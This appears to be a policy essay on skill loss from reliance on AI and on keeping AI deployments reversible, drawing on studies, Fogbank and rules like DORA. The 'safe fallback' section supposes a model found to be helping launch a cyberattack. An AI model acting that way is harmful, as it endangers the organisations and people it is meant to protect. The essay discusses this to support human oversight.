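In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar Python library, a package of ready-made code. They gave a randomly chosen half an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, then took a quiz without AI. The AI group scored about 4 points lower on the 27-point quiz and did not finish the tasks significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, probably because the group without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them. More than half of the participants had at least seven years' coding experience, so the problem affects experienced workers too.

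Quiz scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Four participants who had it write everything averaged 39%, while seven who asked only about concepts averaged 65%. These groups are tiny, and participants chose their own approach, so the second group may just have been keener to learn.

Several larger experiments also found worse performance after people lost AI. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports trials with 1,222 people doing arithmetic and reading tasks. People who had used AI and then lost it did worse and gave up more often than those who never had it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about a thousand school mathematics students. An ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48% but lowered later exam scores by 17%. A version that gave hints instead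 of answers raised practice scores even more and did not detectably lower exam scores.

Other experiments found no harm, or even a benefit. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had 211 undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it. Students who were allowed to use AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher on a test taken without it, and were still 5.1 points ahead a week later. They had spent less time writing and more time reading and searching for information. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) mentions an experiment in which AI helped people while they used it and left no detectable loss of skill afterwards.

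The results probably differ because AI took over different parts of the work. The undergraduates were tested on facts that AI could explain while they read, whereas the programmers were tested on finding errors, which they had not needed to practice while using AI. None of these experiments lasted long enough to show the effects of years of use. Fan points out that AI companies can see how millions of people use their models but not what those people can do without them.

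### When nobody learns the manual method

A worker whose skill has faded can usually recover it faster than a beginner can learn it. A skill is harder to recover if a profession stops training newcomers, because the people who have it eventually retire, as many COBOL programmers had by the late 1990s.

Gradual skill loss is easy to miss. Suppose a bank has 40 people who can assess loan applications by hand, one of them retires each year, and the bank stops hiring juniors because AI does their work. After ten years it still has 30 people with the skill and may see no problem. After 30 years it has only ten left to teach a new generation, all close to retirement.

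Two studies cited by Fan suggest that companies are hiring fewer juniors. One, by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, used American payroll records. Its first version, from August 2025, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work. The other, by Seyed Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger, found that junior employment fell at companies that adopted AI compared with those that did not, mainly because the adopters hired fewer people.

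AI probably contributed to these declines, but the studies do not prove that it was the main cause. Interest rates rose sharply around the time ChatGPT came out, and many technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. Companies that adopt AI early may also differ from others in ways that affect hiring. Neither study measured whether there was a shortage of people with manual skills.

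Hiring juniors is not enough to preserve skills if AI does the work they would have learned from. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), Balepur, Baumler and colleagues asked 54 computer science students to build a simple web game. Some used an AI agent that edited their code directly, and others used a chatbot that gave only short, general examples. Beginners who used the agent produced code as accurate as that of stronger students but understood it less well, so an employer could not tell from the code alone who had learned to program.

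Tests without AI could help people keep their skills. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming contests, from 2018 to 2025. Those whose practice showed stronger signs of reliance on AI generally improved more slowly, but this was not true of users who had qualified for major contests that ban AI. One explanation is that such contests select people who use AI to learn instead of letting it replace their practice.

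AI may also affect other routes into a profession. *Mentorship, Interrupted* (2026) argues that generative AI is disrupting Google Summer of Code, which pairs new programmers with experienced mentors, and that mentors now matter more.

### Unwritten knowledge and Fogbank

Organisations can also lose the knowledge of how to make a technology, even if they keep the documents. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) examines this in bomb design. It distinguishes explicit knowledge, which people can write down and copy, from tacit knowledge, which they pass on mostly by working together. For example, a designer might know from experience which parts of a calculation to distrust without being able to state a rule.

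Their argument has three steps:

1. Nuclear weapons design depends on tacit knowledge as well as on physics and blueprints. MacKenzie and Spinardi drew on interviews with designers and on the history of how the bomb spread. Later programmes generally took longer than the American wartime project, although they knew that a bomb was possible and some had detailed information about it.
2. Tacit knowledge survives only if experienced designers train new ones.
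3. If design work stops for long enough, that knowledge dies out. Anyone who wanted the weapons again would have to reinvent part of the process instead of just copying it.

They argued that the world could "uninvent" nuclear weapons in this limited sense, but did not claim that the physics would disappear or that nobody could ever build a bomb again.

This happened in the United States with Fogbank, a secret material in the W76 warhead, which submarines carry. A plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, had stopped making it by the early 1990s. In 2000 the government decided to make more so that it could refurbish old warheads. TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* reports that by then the agency responsible had lost almost all its knowledge of how to make it.

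Engineers had a tentative process by March 2007, but the material had problems in the final tests. The agency made the project a top priority that September, but the next attempt also failed. Finding a method that worked took another year and an extra $69 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Fog of War*. The Navy received its first refurbished warhead seven months later.

The Los Alamos weapons laboratory later traced part of the difficulty to a missing impurity. The original process had depended on the impurity, which modern purification removed from one of the ingredients. The original workers had not known that it mattered, so even perfect records of what they knew would have left it out.

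The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, citing a 2009 review by Congress's audit office, argued that poor planning and management contributed at least as much to the Fogbank delay as a shortage of trained staff did. It was responding to press reports that used Fogbank to raise doubts about the programmes for maintaining old warheads. The two explanations are compatible, because a well-run programme would have made a trial batch early enough to reveal what knowledge had been lost.

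AI models are less likely to be lost in this way, because anyone with a copy of a model's weights can run it without knowing how to train another. Programs that people build with AI are more vulnerable. In the experiment by Balepur and colleagues, students who used the agent finished their game faster and more accurately but did much worse on questions about their own code. They were only slightly better at extending it without the agent, and worse once the comparison accounted for their better starting point.

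The Oak Ridge workers knew how to make Fogbank while they were making it, but if an AI agent writes a company's payroll software, perhaps nobody ever understands it. After a shutdown, the company would have to work out, without the agent that wrote it, how the software operates before it could safely change it.

### Which skills are worth keeping

People have always let skills go when a better tool came along, and mostly they were right to. Most accountants can't add long columns of figures as fast as their predecessors did, but they can spend the time they would have needed for practice on other work. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (van de Sande and colleagues, 2025), a reply to the Polish study, similarly argues that doctors who leave part of a task to AI can redirect their attention to other parts, such as making sure they have inspected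 the whole bowel. According to the reply, this is unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities that people need when AI is missing, impaired or misleading.

AI can also do enough good to outweigh some loss of skill. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women in which breast screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and reduced the work of reading scans by 44%. Even if the doctors became somewhat worse at reading scans without AI, patients would probably still be better off as long as the AI kept running.

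Losing skills can even be useful. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, Mackenzie and Spinardi welcomed the possible loss of bomb-making skills. In *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, Ritchie (2023) treats the loss of tacit knowledge as part of making disarmament hard to reverse.

Most lost skills are therefore no cause for concern. To decide which ones to keep, an organisation can compare the harm it would suffer if the system stopped with the time it would need to retrain people:

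avoidable harm = weekly harm from the missing skill × weeks needed to retrain

Suppose a clinic does 100 colonoscopies a week, and AI helps it find adenomas in three more patients each week. If the AI stopped, doctors who never practised without it would miss adenomas in six patients a week whom they would have caught with regular practice. To stay in practice, they would have to do ten of the 100 weekly examinations without AI, and would miss adenomas in about 16 more patients a year as a result.

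- If retraining takes four weeks, a shutdown costs 24 patients. Practice is worthwhile only if the chance of a shutdown is more than about two in three each year.
- If retraining takes a year, a shutdown costs 312 patients. Practice is then worthwhile if the chance is more than about one in 20.

These numbers are invented, and the Polish doctors' results give some reason to doubt that occasional practice would be enough. But the example shows how much depends on retraining time, which an organisation can estimate better than the chance of a government order.

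Some skills are needed too soon after a technology stops working for people to relearn them. A pilot whose automation stops during a landing has no time to retrain, so every pilot must still be able to land by hand. A marketing department that loses its AI model, however, can usually wait a few days while its staff get used to writing again.

The test applies only when a system stops. People also need some skills while it is running, to notice when it is wrong. A programmer who cannot find errors cannot check AI-written code well, even if the AI never goes offline, and companies may want to keep that skill whatever the test's result.

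How long retraining takes also depends on whether anyone can still teach the manual method. It might take weeks if experienced people are available, but several years if a team has to rediscover the method, as the Fogbank engineers did. If the work can wait a few weeks, an organisation could let most of its staff rely on AI and pay a few to stay good enough at the manual method to teach the rest.

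## Keeping AI deployments reversible

Keeping a few people in practice helps only if an organisation knows which of its work would stop without AI and can get that work to them in time. A deployment is reversible if the organisation can end it within a known time, at a known cost, and without unacceptable harm to the people who rely on it. An organisation would achieve this by listing its uses of AI, arranging a fallback for the important ones, planning how to leave its suppliers, and then practising with the AI switched off. Governments can make each step easier or compulsory.

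### Why start early

In 1980 the British academic David Collingridge described a dilemma in controlling technology. A new technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify changing it. By the time the harms are clear, people have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. CFCs fit this description. In 1930 manufacturers could have chosen another gas with little trouble, but until the 1970s nobody suspected that CFCs destroyed ozone.

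Because forecasts of harm are unreliable, Collingridge favoured decisions that people can easily correct later. On this view, a company must be able to stop using its AI model if the model turns out to be biased or dangerous, or is banned, but it doesn't have to predict whether any of this will happen.

Some technologies were removed late despite early warnings. Doctors warned about lead in petrol in the 1920s, after workers making the additive had died. The House intelligence committee warned about Huawei more than seven years before Congress acted. In both cases people had reason to act while removal was still cheap, but they lost the argument. A rule requiring AI deployments to be reversible from the start would not depend on anyone winning that argument.

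Many uses of AI are still at an early stage. The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) reports that financial firms seemed to make only limited use of generative AI for critical work. Most of the AI uses that American agencies listed for 2025 were in development or on trial, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. But reliance is growing. Outside suppliers provided 33% of the AI uses in British financial services in 2024, up from 17% two years earlier. By the end of 2025, more than three-quarters of the largest American agencies had each given a chatbot to at least 10,000 employees.

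Shutdown orders are also becoming more likely. *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) describes three bills on stopping or controlling AI that members of the US Congress introduced between July and September.

### Mapping the uses

A list of uses is only part of a dependency map. The Department of Health and Human Services reports more uses of AI than any other American agency, yet it began looking for its dependencies on Claude only after it had decided to cut off access.

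For each use of AI, a full map would record:

- the task and the person responsible for it
- the exact model and version, including any alias such as "latest"
- every company between the organisation and the model
- the programs, staff and customers that use the output, and the format they need
- how long the work can wait if the AI stops
- the fallback, and when someone last tested it

Earlier removals ran into problems because details like these were missing, such as which aliases pointed to Fable 5 and which equipment worked only with Huawei radios.

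An organisation can find most of its direct uses of AI models by sending all requests through one gateway, a program that records which software asked for which model. Indirect uses are harder to find because they happen on suppliers' computers. The organisation has to ask its suppliers which models their products contain, and it can require them by contract to announce changes. A law limiting suppliers' liability for honest answers, like the one Congress passed in 1998, might make them more willing to answer.

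Staff may also use AI without permission, for instance by pasting a customer's letter into a chatbot on a personal account. Network records and expense claims reveal some of this, but not what people do on their own phones. Employees are more likely to admit to unapproved use if their managers promise not to punish them and offer an approved tool. Such use can matter a lot, for example if a team's monthly accounts depend on one person's private subscription.

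#### The American inventories

OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) tells American agencies to list every AI use they are developing, testing or running, or have recently retired. This includes AI built into vendors' products. For each use, the agency gives the purpose, expected benefits, outputs and vendor, among other details. But the form has no field for the model, so a product built on Claude might be listed only under the seller's name. The form also has no fields for what relies on the AI or what would take over if it were switched off.

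Agencies can report 20 common commercial uses in bulk, including drafting documents, writing code and protecting computer systems. An agency where AI writes half the software could report all of that work in one line. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt, so the inventory would not have helped the Pentagon find where it was using Claude.

The form does ask whether a use has a "fail-safe" that reduces the risk of significant harm, but only if the use is fully deployed and "high-impact". Agencies classed just 12% of uses as high-impact. To qualify, an AI system must be the "principal basis" for a decision or action. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution told FedScoop that this test was "extremely narrow". A summary that a doctor reads before choosing a treatment might not count, even though hospital staff would immediately notice its absence.

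The inventory totals are a poor measure of how much agencies rely on AI. The 2025 inventory lists 3,611 uses at 56 agencies, 105% more than the year before, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). FedScoop puts the rise at nearly 70%, probably because it started from a larger count for 2024. NASA's entries rose from 18 to 425, but the agency said this was because it had begun to include research projects and that its actual use had not changed much.

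Some agencies have also ignored the rules or followed them poorly. GAO checked 20 agencies' inventories for fiscal 2022 and found that only five gave complete information. The Small Business Administration published no inventory for 2021 to 2024, according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that the IRS's inventory still left out some of its AI uses.

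#### The European register

European financial firms have to record more useful information about their reliance on technology suppliers. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and similar firms to keep a register of their contracts with these suppliers. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2956* (2024) sets out the template. A firm records whether each business function is critical, the target time in hours for restoring it, and how much harm its loss would do. If a supplier supports a critical function, the firm also grades how hard that supplier would be to replace. It then states whether it has an exit plan, could do the work itself, and has identified another supplier.

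However, AI is hard to see in this register. None of the form's 19 types of service is AI, so a language model would probably appear as cloud software or data analysis. Firms have to list their suppliers' suppliers only when those suppliers support a critical function. An employee's personal chatbot account would probably not appear, because the register covers the firm's contracts.

| What to record | American inventory | DORA register |
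|---|---|---|
| Task | yes | yes, by business function |
| Exact model | no, only the vendor | no |
| Suppliers' suppliers | no | only behind critical functions |
| What relies on the AI | no | partly, through the business function |
| How long the work can wait | no | yes, as a target |
| Fallback | whether a fail-safe exists, for deployed high-impact uses | other suppliers and exit plans, for critical functions |
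| Last test of the fallback | no | no |

The register also takes a lot of work to fill in. AFME's *DORA Register of Information* (2025), a paper from a trade association for banks, calls it one of the hardest parts of DORA to implement. For example, the register requires an identification code for each supplier, but suppliers do not generally have to obtain one. FESE (2025), which represents stock exchanges, complained that the required information was "extremely granular". Both groups have an interest in lighter rules, but regulators have had trouble with the data too. According to the Central Bank of Ireland's *Reporting Registers of Information*, the European Banking Authority added an extra check on the data's quality in 2026.

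The registers do give regulators information that no single firm has. Regulators use it to identify suppliers that much of the financial system depends on, and they designated 19 of these suppliers in 2025, according to Finance Magnates' *EU Regulators Advance Third-Party ICT Oversight Under DORA and Reiterate Crypto Warnings*.

The United States could get much of the same benefit by adding three questions to its own form: which model an agency uses, what relies on it, and what would replace it. An organisation can keep its costs down by starting with the uses whose loss would do harm within a week, much as year 2000 teams started with their most critical systems.

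### Choosing a fallback

The fallback for an AI model can be another model, an ordinary program or people. What works depends on what has stopped:

| Fallback | One model stops | One supplier stops | All advanced models stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same supplier's older model | works | fails | works only if the order does not cover it |
| A rival's advanced model | works | works | fails |
| A small downloaded model | works | works | probably works |
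| Rules-based software | works | works | works |
| Staff | works | works | works |

Rules-based software follows instructions that programmers wrote in advance. An insurer's program might pay any windscreen claim under €300 if the customer has made no other claim that year. It cannot interpret a letter, but it can handle many simple cases quickly. A small model is more flexible. The Financial Stability Board notes that firms can run downloaded models on their own computers, which makes them less dependent on a supplier.

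Businesses often hear that they need a second supplier. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026), for example, suggests a redundant system that can switch immediately to another model. A second supplier protects against a dispute like the Pentagon's, but not against an order that covers every advanced model.

A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose two suppliers each fail on 1% of days, independently of each other. Both fail together on 0.01% of days, which comes to about 0.04 days a year. Now add a 2% chance each year of an order that stops both for 14 days:

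0.02 × 14 = 0.28 days a year

In this invented example, the customer loses nearly eight times as many days to the order as to ordinary faults. A third supplier would make ordinary faults even rarer but would not change the 0.28.

An ordinary fault could also disable two AI suppliers at once, because both might run their models on the same company's servers. The Financial Stability Board cites a British survey in which three companies accounted for about three-quarters of financial firms' cloud use. The board warns, too, that a firm with too many suppliers may find its systems hard to manage.

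#### The "safe fallback" proposal

A proposal called "safe fallback" is meant for cases in which the newest AI systems are themselves the danger. Regulators would require AI companies to have a plan for quickly moving each important use to a weaker but more trustworthy system, often an older model and sometimes software without AI.

Suppose many companies use a new model to watch for cyberattacks, and its developer receives credible reports that the model is helping to launch one. Under the proposal:

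1. The developer sends its customers a fallback notice.
2. It immediately redirects their requests to an older model and adjusts the prompts to suit that model.
3. Customers bring in security staff to watch for anything the older model misses.
4. The new model returns once the developer has found and fixed the problem.

The developer and its customers would agree on these measures and test them in advance, as hospitals install backup generators before the power fails. The case for making this compulsory is that an AI company keeps the profits from a running model but would bear only part of the harm from a catastrophe, so without a requirement it may wait too long to switch the model off.

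Anthropic did part of this in June 2026 by moving some of Fable 5's users to an older model. But the older model could also do what Amazon had reported, so it would not have been a safe fallback if that ability had been dangerous. The proposal mostly doesn't specify what customers should fall back to.

AI companies retire their models so quickly that a regulator might also have to make the companies keep an older model available, with enough computing power for everyone who would need it at the same time.

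### Two weeks without AI at an insurer

If an order covers every advanced model, much of the work falls to people, and an organisation needs to know how many it would need. Suppose an insurer receives 10,000 claims a day and handles all of them with AI. Without AI, its staff can handle 3,000. If the AI stops for 14 days, the number of claims waiting at the end is:

days stopped × (claims received per day − claims handled per day)
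= 14 × (10,000 − 3,000) = 98,000

When the AI comes back, the insurer pays for overtime and handles 12,000 claims a day. New claims keep arriving, so only 2,000 of these come out of the backlog:

claims waiting ÷ (claims handled per day − claims received per day)
= 98,000 ÷ (12,000 − 10,000) = 49 days

A two-week stop therefore disrupts the insurer for nine weeks. If staff handle claims in the order they arrive, the longest wait is nearly ten days. If the insurer had less spare capacity and could handle only 10,500 claims a day after the stop, it would need 196 days to catch up.

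Now suppose the insurer has kept people in other jobs who can still assess claims by hand, and calls them in when the AI stops:

| Claims handled per day without AI | Waiting after 14 days | Days to clear at 12,000 a day | Days to clear if the extra people stay on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 98,000 | 49 | – |
| 6,000 | 56,000 | 28 | 11 |
| 8,000 | 28,000 | 14 | 4 |

In the last column, the extra people keep assessing claims by hand after the AI returns. They handle 3,000 claims a day, which brings the insurer's total to 15,000 a day and clears the backlog in 11 days instead of 49.

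If one person can assess 20 claims a day, those 3,000 claims need 150 people. Paying them €60,000 each to wait for an emergency would cost €9 million a year. But if they do other work and spend one day in 20 practising, the practice costs about €450,000 a year.

The insurer can reduce the harm further by handling urgent claims first. Suppose 2,000 of each day's claims are urgent, such as those from families who have lost their homes in a fire. The original staff can process 3,000 claims a day, so they can deal with all the urgent ones on the day they arrive. The longest wait for everyone else rises from about 10 days to about 12, a small delay that is worth accepting to help people who cannot wait.

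These figures are for a case in which only one insurer is affected. If an order stopped AI at every insurer, they would all be looking for temporary claims staff in the same week, just as the rural carriers all looked for tower crews at once.

### Planning the exit

An organisation also needs a way to leave its AI supplier for good. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires financial firms to have an exit strategy for every technology service that supports a critical function. They must be able to leave without disrupting their business, breaking financial rules or giving clients a worse service. They have to test their exit plans, identify alternatives, and plan how to move the work and data to another supplier or back in-house. Before signing a contract, they must consider whether the supplier would be hard to replace.

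Any firm would face some disruption if it lost its AI model in an afternoon. DORA requires contingency measures that keep the business going in such cases, but it lets the firm decide what these should be.

The EU Data Act gives customers further help by limiting what a supplier can demand when they leave. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) says the act covers most companies that provide software, platforms or computing infrastructure over the internet, which probably includes most of those that rent out AI models. Its main rules are:

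- A supplier cannot require more than two months' notice, even under contracts that customers signed before the rules took effect in September 2025.
- It must support the move within 30 days, or up to seven months if 30 days is not technically feasible, according to Mishcon de Reya's *EU Data Act*.
- The customer then has at least another 30 days to retrieve its data, according to a copy of the rules published by DATUREX, a German data-protection firm.
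- From 12 January 2027 the supplier cannot charge for the move.

With two months' notice, an ordinary switch could take about three months, and one with the longest extension about nine. This is quick enough for most commercial disputes but too slow for an order like the one in June, which took effect within hours.

Leaving a supplier can still be expensive. Suppliers may charge a penalty if a customer ends a fixed-term contract early. They can also charge for moving data while a customer runs two suppliers in parallel, as Technology's Legal Edge's *The digital decade and its transformative impact on cloud* (2025) points out. Running both in parallel is usually the safest way to switch, and BT and the Pentagon chose to do it.

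A supplier may also hold back data about the internal workings of its service to protect trade secrets. An insurer that had paid for a model trained on its past claims would get the claims back, but might not get the model. It should therefore keep its own copies of its prompts, its rules for assessing claims, and a few thousand past claims with the correct decisions. The past claims may be the most valuable, because the insurer can use them to test any replacement within hours.

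It also needs money when the work starts, which most of the rural carriers did not have. DORA's exit rules do not require firms to set money aside, but a firm can do so anyway. If the insurer expects a change of supplier to cost €2 million, it might reserve €3.6 million, since the average IT project in the research on overruns cost 1.8 times its estimate. Governments could require such reserves for critical services. The United States already requires owners of nuclear power stations to save for dismantling them while the stations are still running.

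### Practising with the AI switched off

The insurer's figure of 3,000 claims a day is a guess until its staff have tried it. DORA requires financial firms to test the systems behind their critical functions every year, but it doesn't specifically require a test of working without AI.

A drill can measure how well people work without AI, or find programs that nobody knew depended on it. To measure staff performance, the insurer lets the AI process claims in the background but hides its answers from the staff. It can then compare their decisions with the AI's and have an expert settle the differences. To find the dependent programs, engineers have to block every request to the model and see what breaks. Blocking requests is riskier for customers, so someone must have the authority to end the drill at any time.

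A sensible first step is a meeting in which each team explains, hour by hour, what it would do if the AI stopped. The insurer can then block the model for one team for an hour, then for a whole department for a day, and eventually for three days. A short drill misses problems that build up slowly, such as tired staff and a growing backlog.

Managers should decide in advance what counts as passing, or they will be tempted to call any result a success. For a three-day drill, the insurer could require that:

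- staff take over within two hours
- they settle every urgent claim on the day it arrives
- they handle at least 3,000 claims a day, so that no more than 21,000 are waiting at the end
- they make no more serious errors than the insurer normally accepts
- nothing stops working that the dependency map had missed

The people on the normal rota should do the work during a drill. If managers bring in their best assessors for the day, the drill shows only what the company can do when it knows the date in advance. A failed drill is useful because it shows where to spend money next, but staff will arrange easy drills if managers punish failure.

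The drill should include switching the AI back on. For the first day or so, staff can keep making the decisions while the AI only advises, so that they notice any change in its behavior. After a real emergency, the insurer would also have to confirm that someone had fixed the original fault.

Regulators can run a drill across many companies at once, which a single company cannot. If every large insurer switched off its AI on the same day, regulators would learn whether the insurers were all counting on the same temporary staff or small model. Unlike the data-centre exercises in Sobel's clause, such a drill would involve the companies that use the AI.

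### What reversibility costs

These preparations cost money every year, and a general shutdown may never come, but they also help with ordinary failures. Almost a third of the major technology incidents in European finance in 2025 involved suppliers or other outside organisations, according to a summary by Spain's financial markets regulator (CNMV, *Report on major ICT-related incidents in the EU financial sector 2025*, 2026). A company that can change models easily can also move to a better or cheaper one. But for many uses, such as writing advertisements, even a simple fallback may not be worth the trouble, because the work can wait.

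A company that prepares may also lose business to one that does not, though the risk depends on the kind of preparation. The imaginary insurer handles about 3.65 million claims a year, so the €450,000 it spends on practice adds about 12 cents to the cost of each claim. Few customers would leave over that. Keeping 150 people idle would add about €2.50 a claim, which a competitor could undercut more easily.

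A rule that applies to every insurer removes most of this disadvantage within a country, and DORA has a similar effect across the EU. Neither helps a company that competes with firms outside the area covered. Governments could reduce the burden by requiring fallbacks only where stopping an AI system would endanger lives or essential services.

Weak incentives are a more serious problem than cost. If AI stopped everywhere, customers would find it hard to blame their insurer for a delay they would have faced at any other, and the government might well step in to help. Managers therefore have little reason to do more than fill in the form. A Financial Stability Board survey of authorities in 19 jurisdictions also found little evidence that supervisors were examining in depth whether firms could replace their AI services.

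More paperwork would probably not change this. A regulator could attend some drills unannounced and limit how much critical work a firm gives to AI until the firm passes one. This would give managers a reason to prepare, because they would have to show that they could cope without AI before expanding their use of it.

The last objection is that if AI is easy to switch off, governments could abuse that power. If every bank and hospital could manage without AI, a minister might order a shutdown for weak reasons, or to punish a company. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that this fear is reasonable, although the two courts disagreed about whether the government had retaliated against the company.

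Foreign governments are also a concern. Kelly reports that 74% of respondents to a survey by the software company Proton worried that someone could cut off their access to services. Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, said dependence on foreign suppliers gave other countries "an effective kill switch" over Britain's infrastructure. Both companies benefit from this fear because they sell alternatives to the big American services, but the suspension of Fable 5 did cut off customers around the world.

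A good fallback makes a shutdown less harmful, which could make officials more willing to order one. But it also protects people from a bad order. A hospital that can manage for a month without its AI supplier is harder to threaten and has time to go to court. Keeping hospitals dependent on AI just to discourage ministers from switching it off would be a mistake, because legislators can restrain ministers more directly, for instance by making an emergency order expire after two weeks unless a judge renews it.
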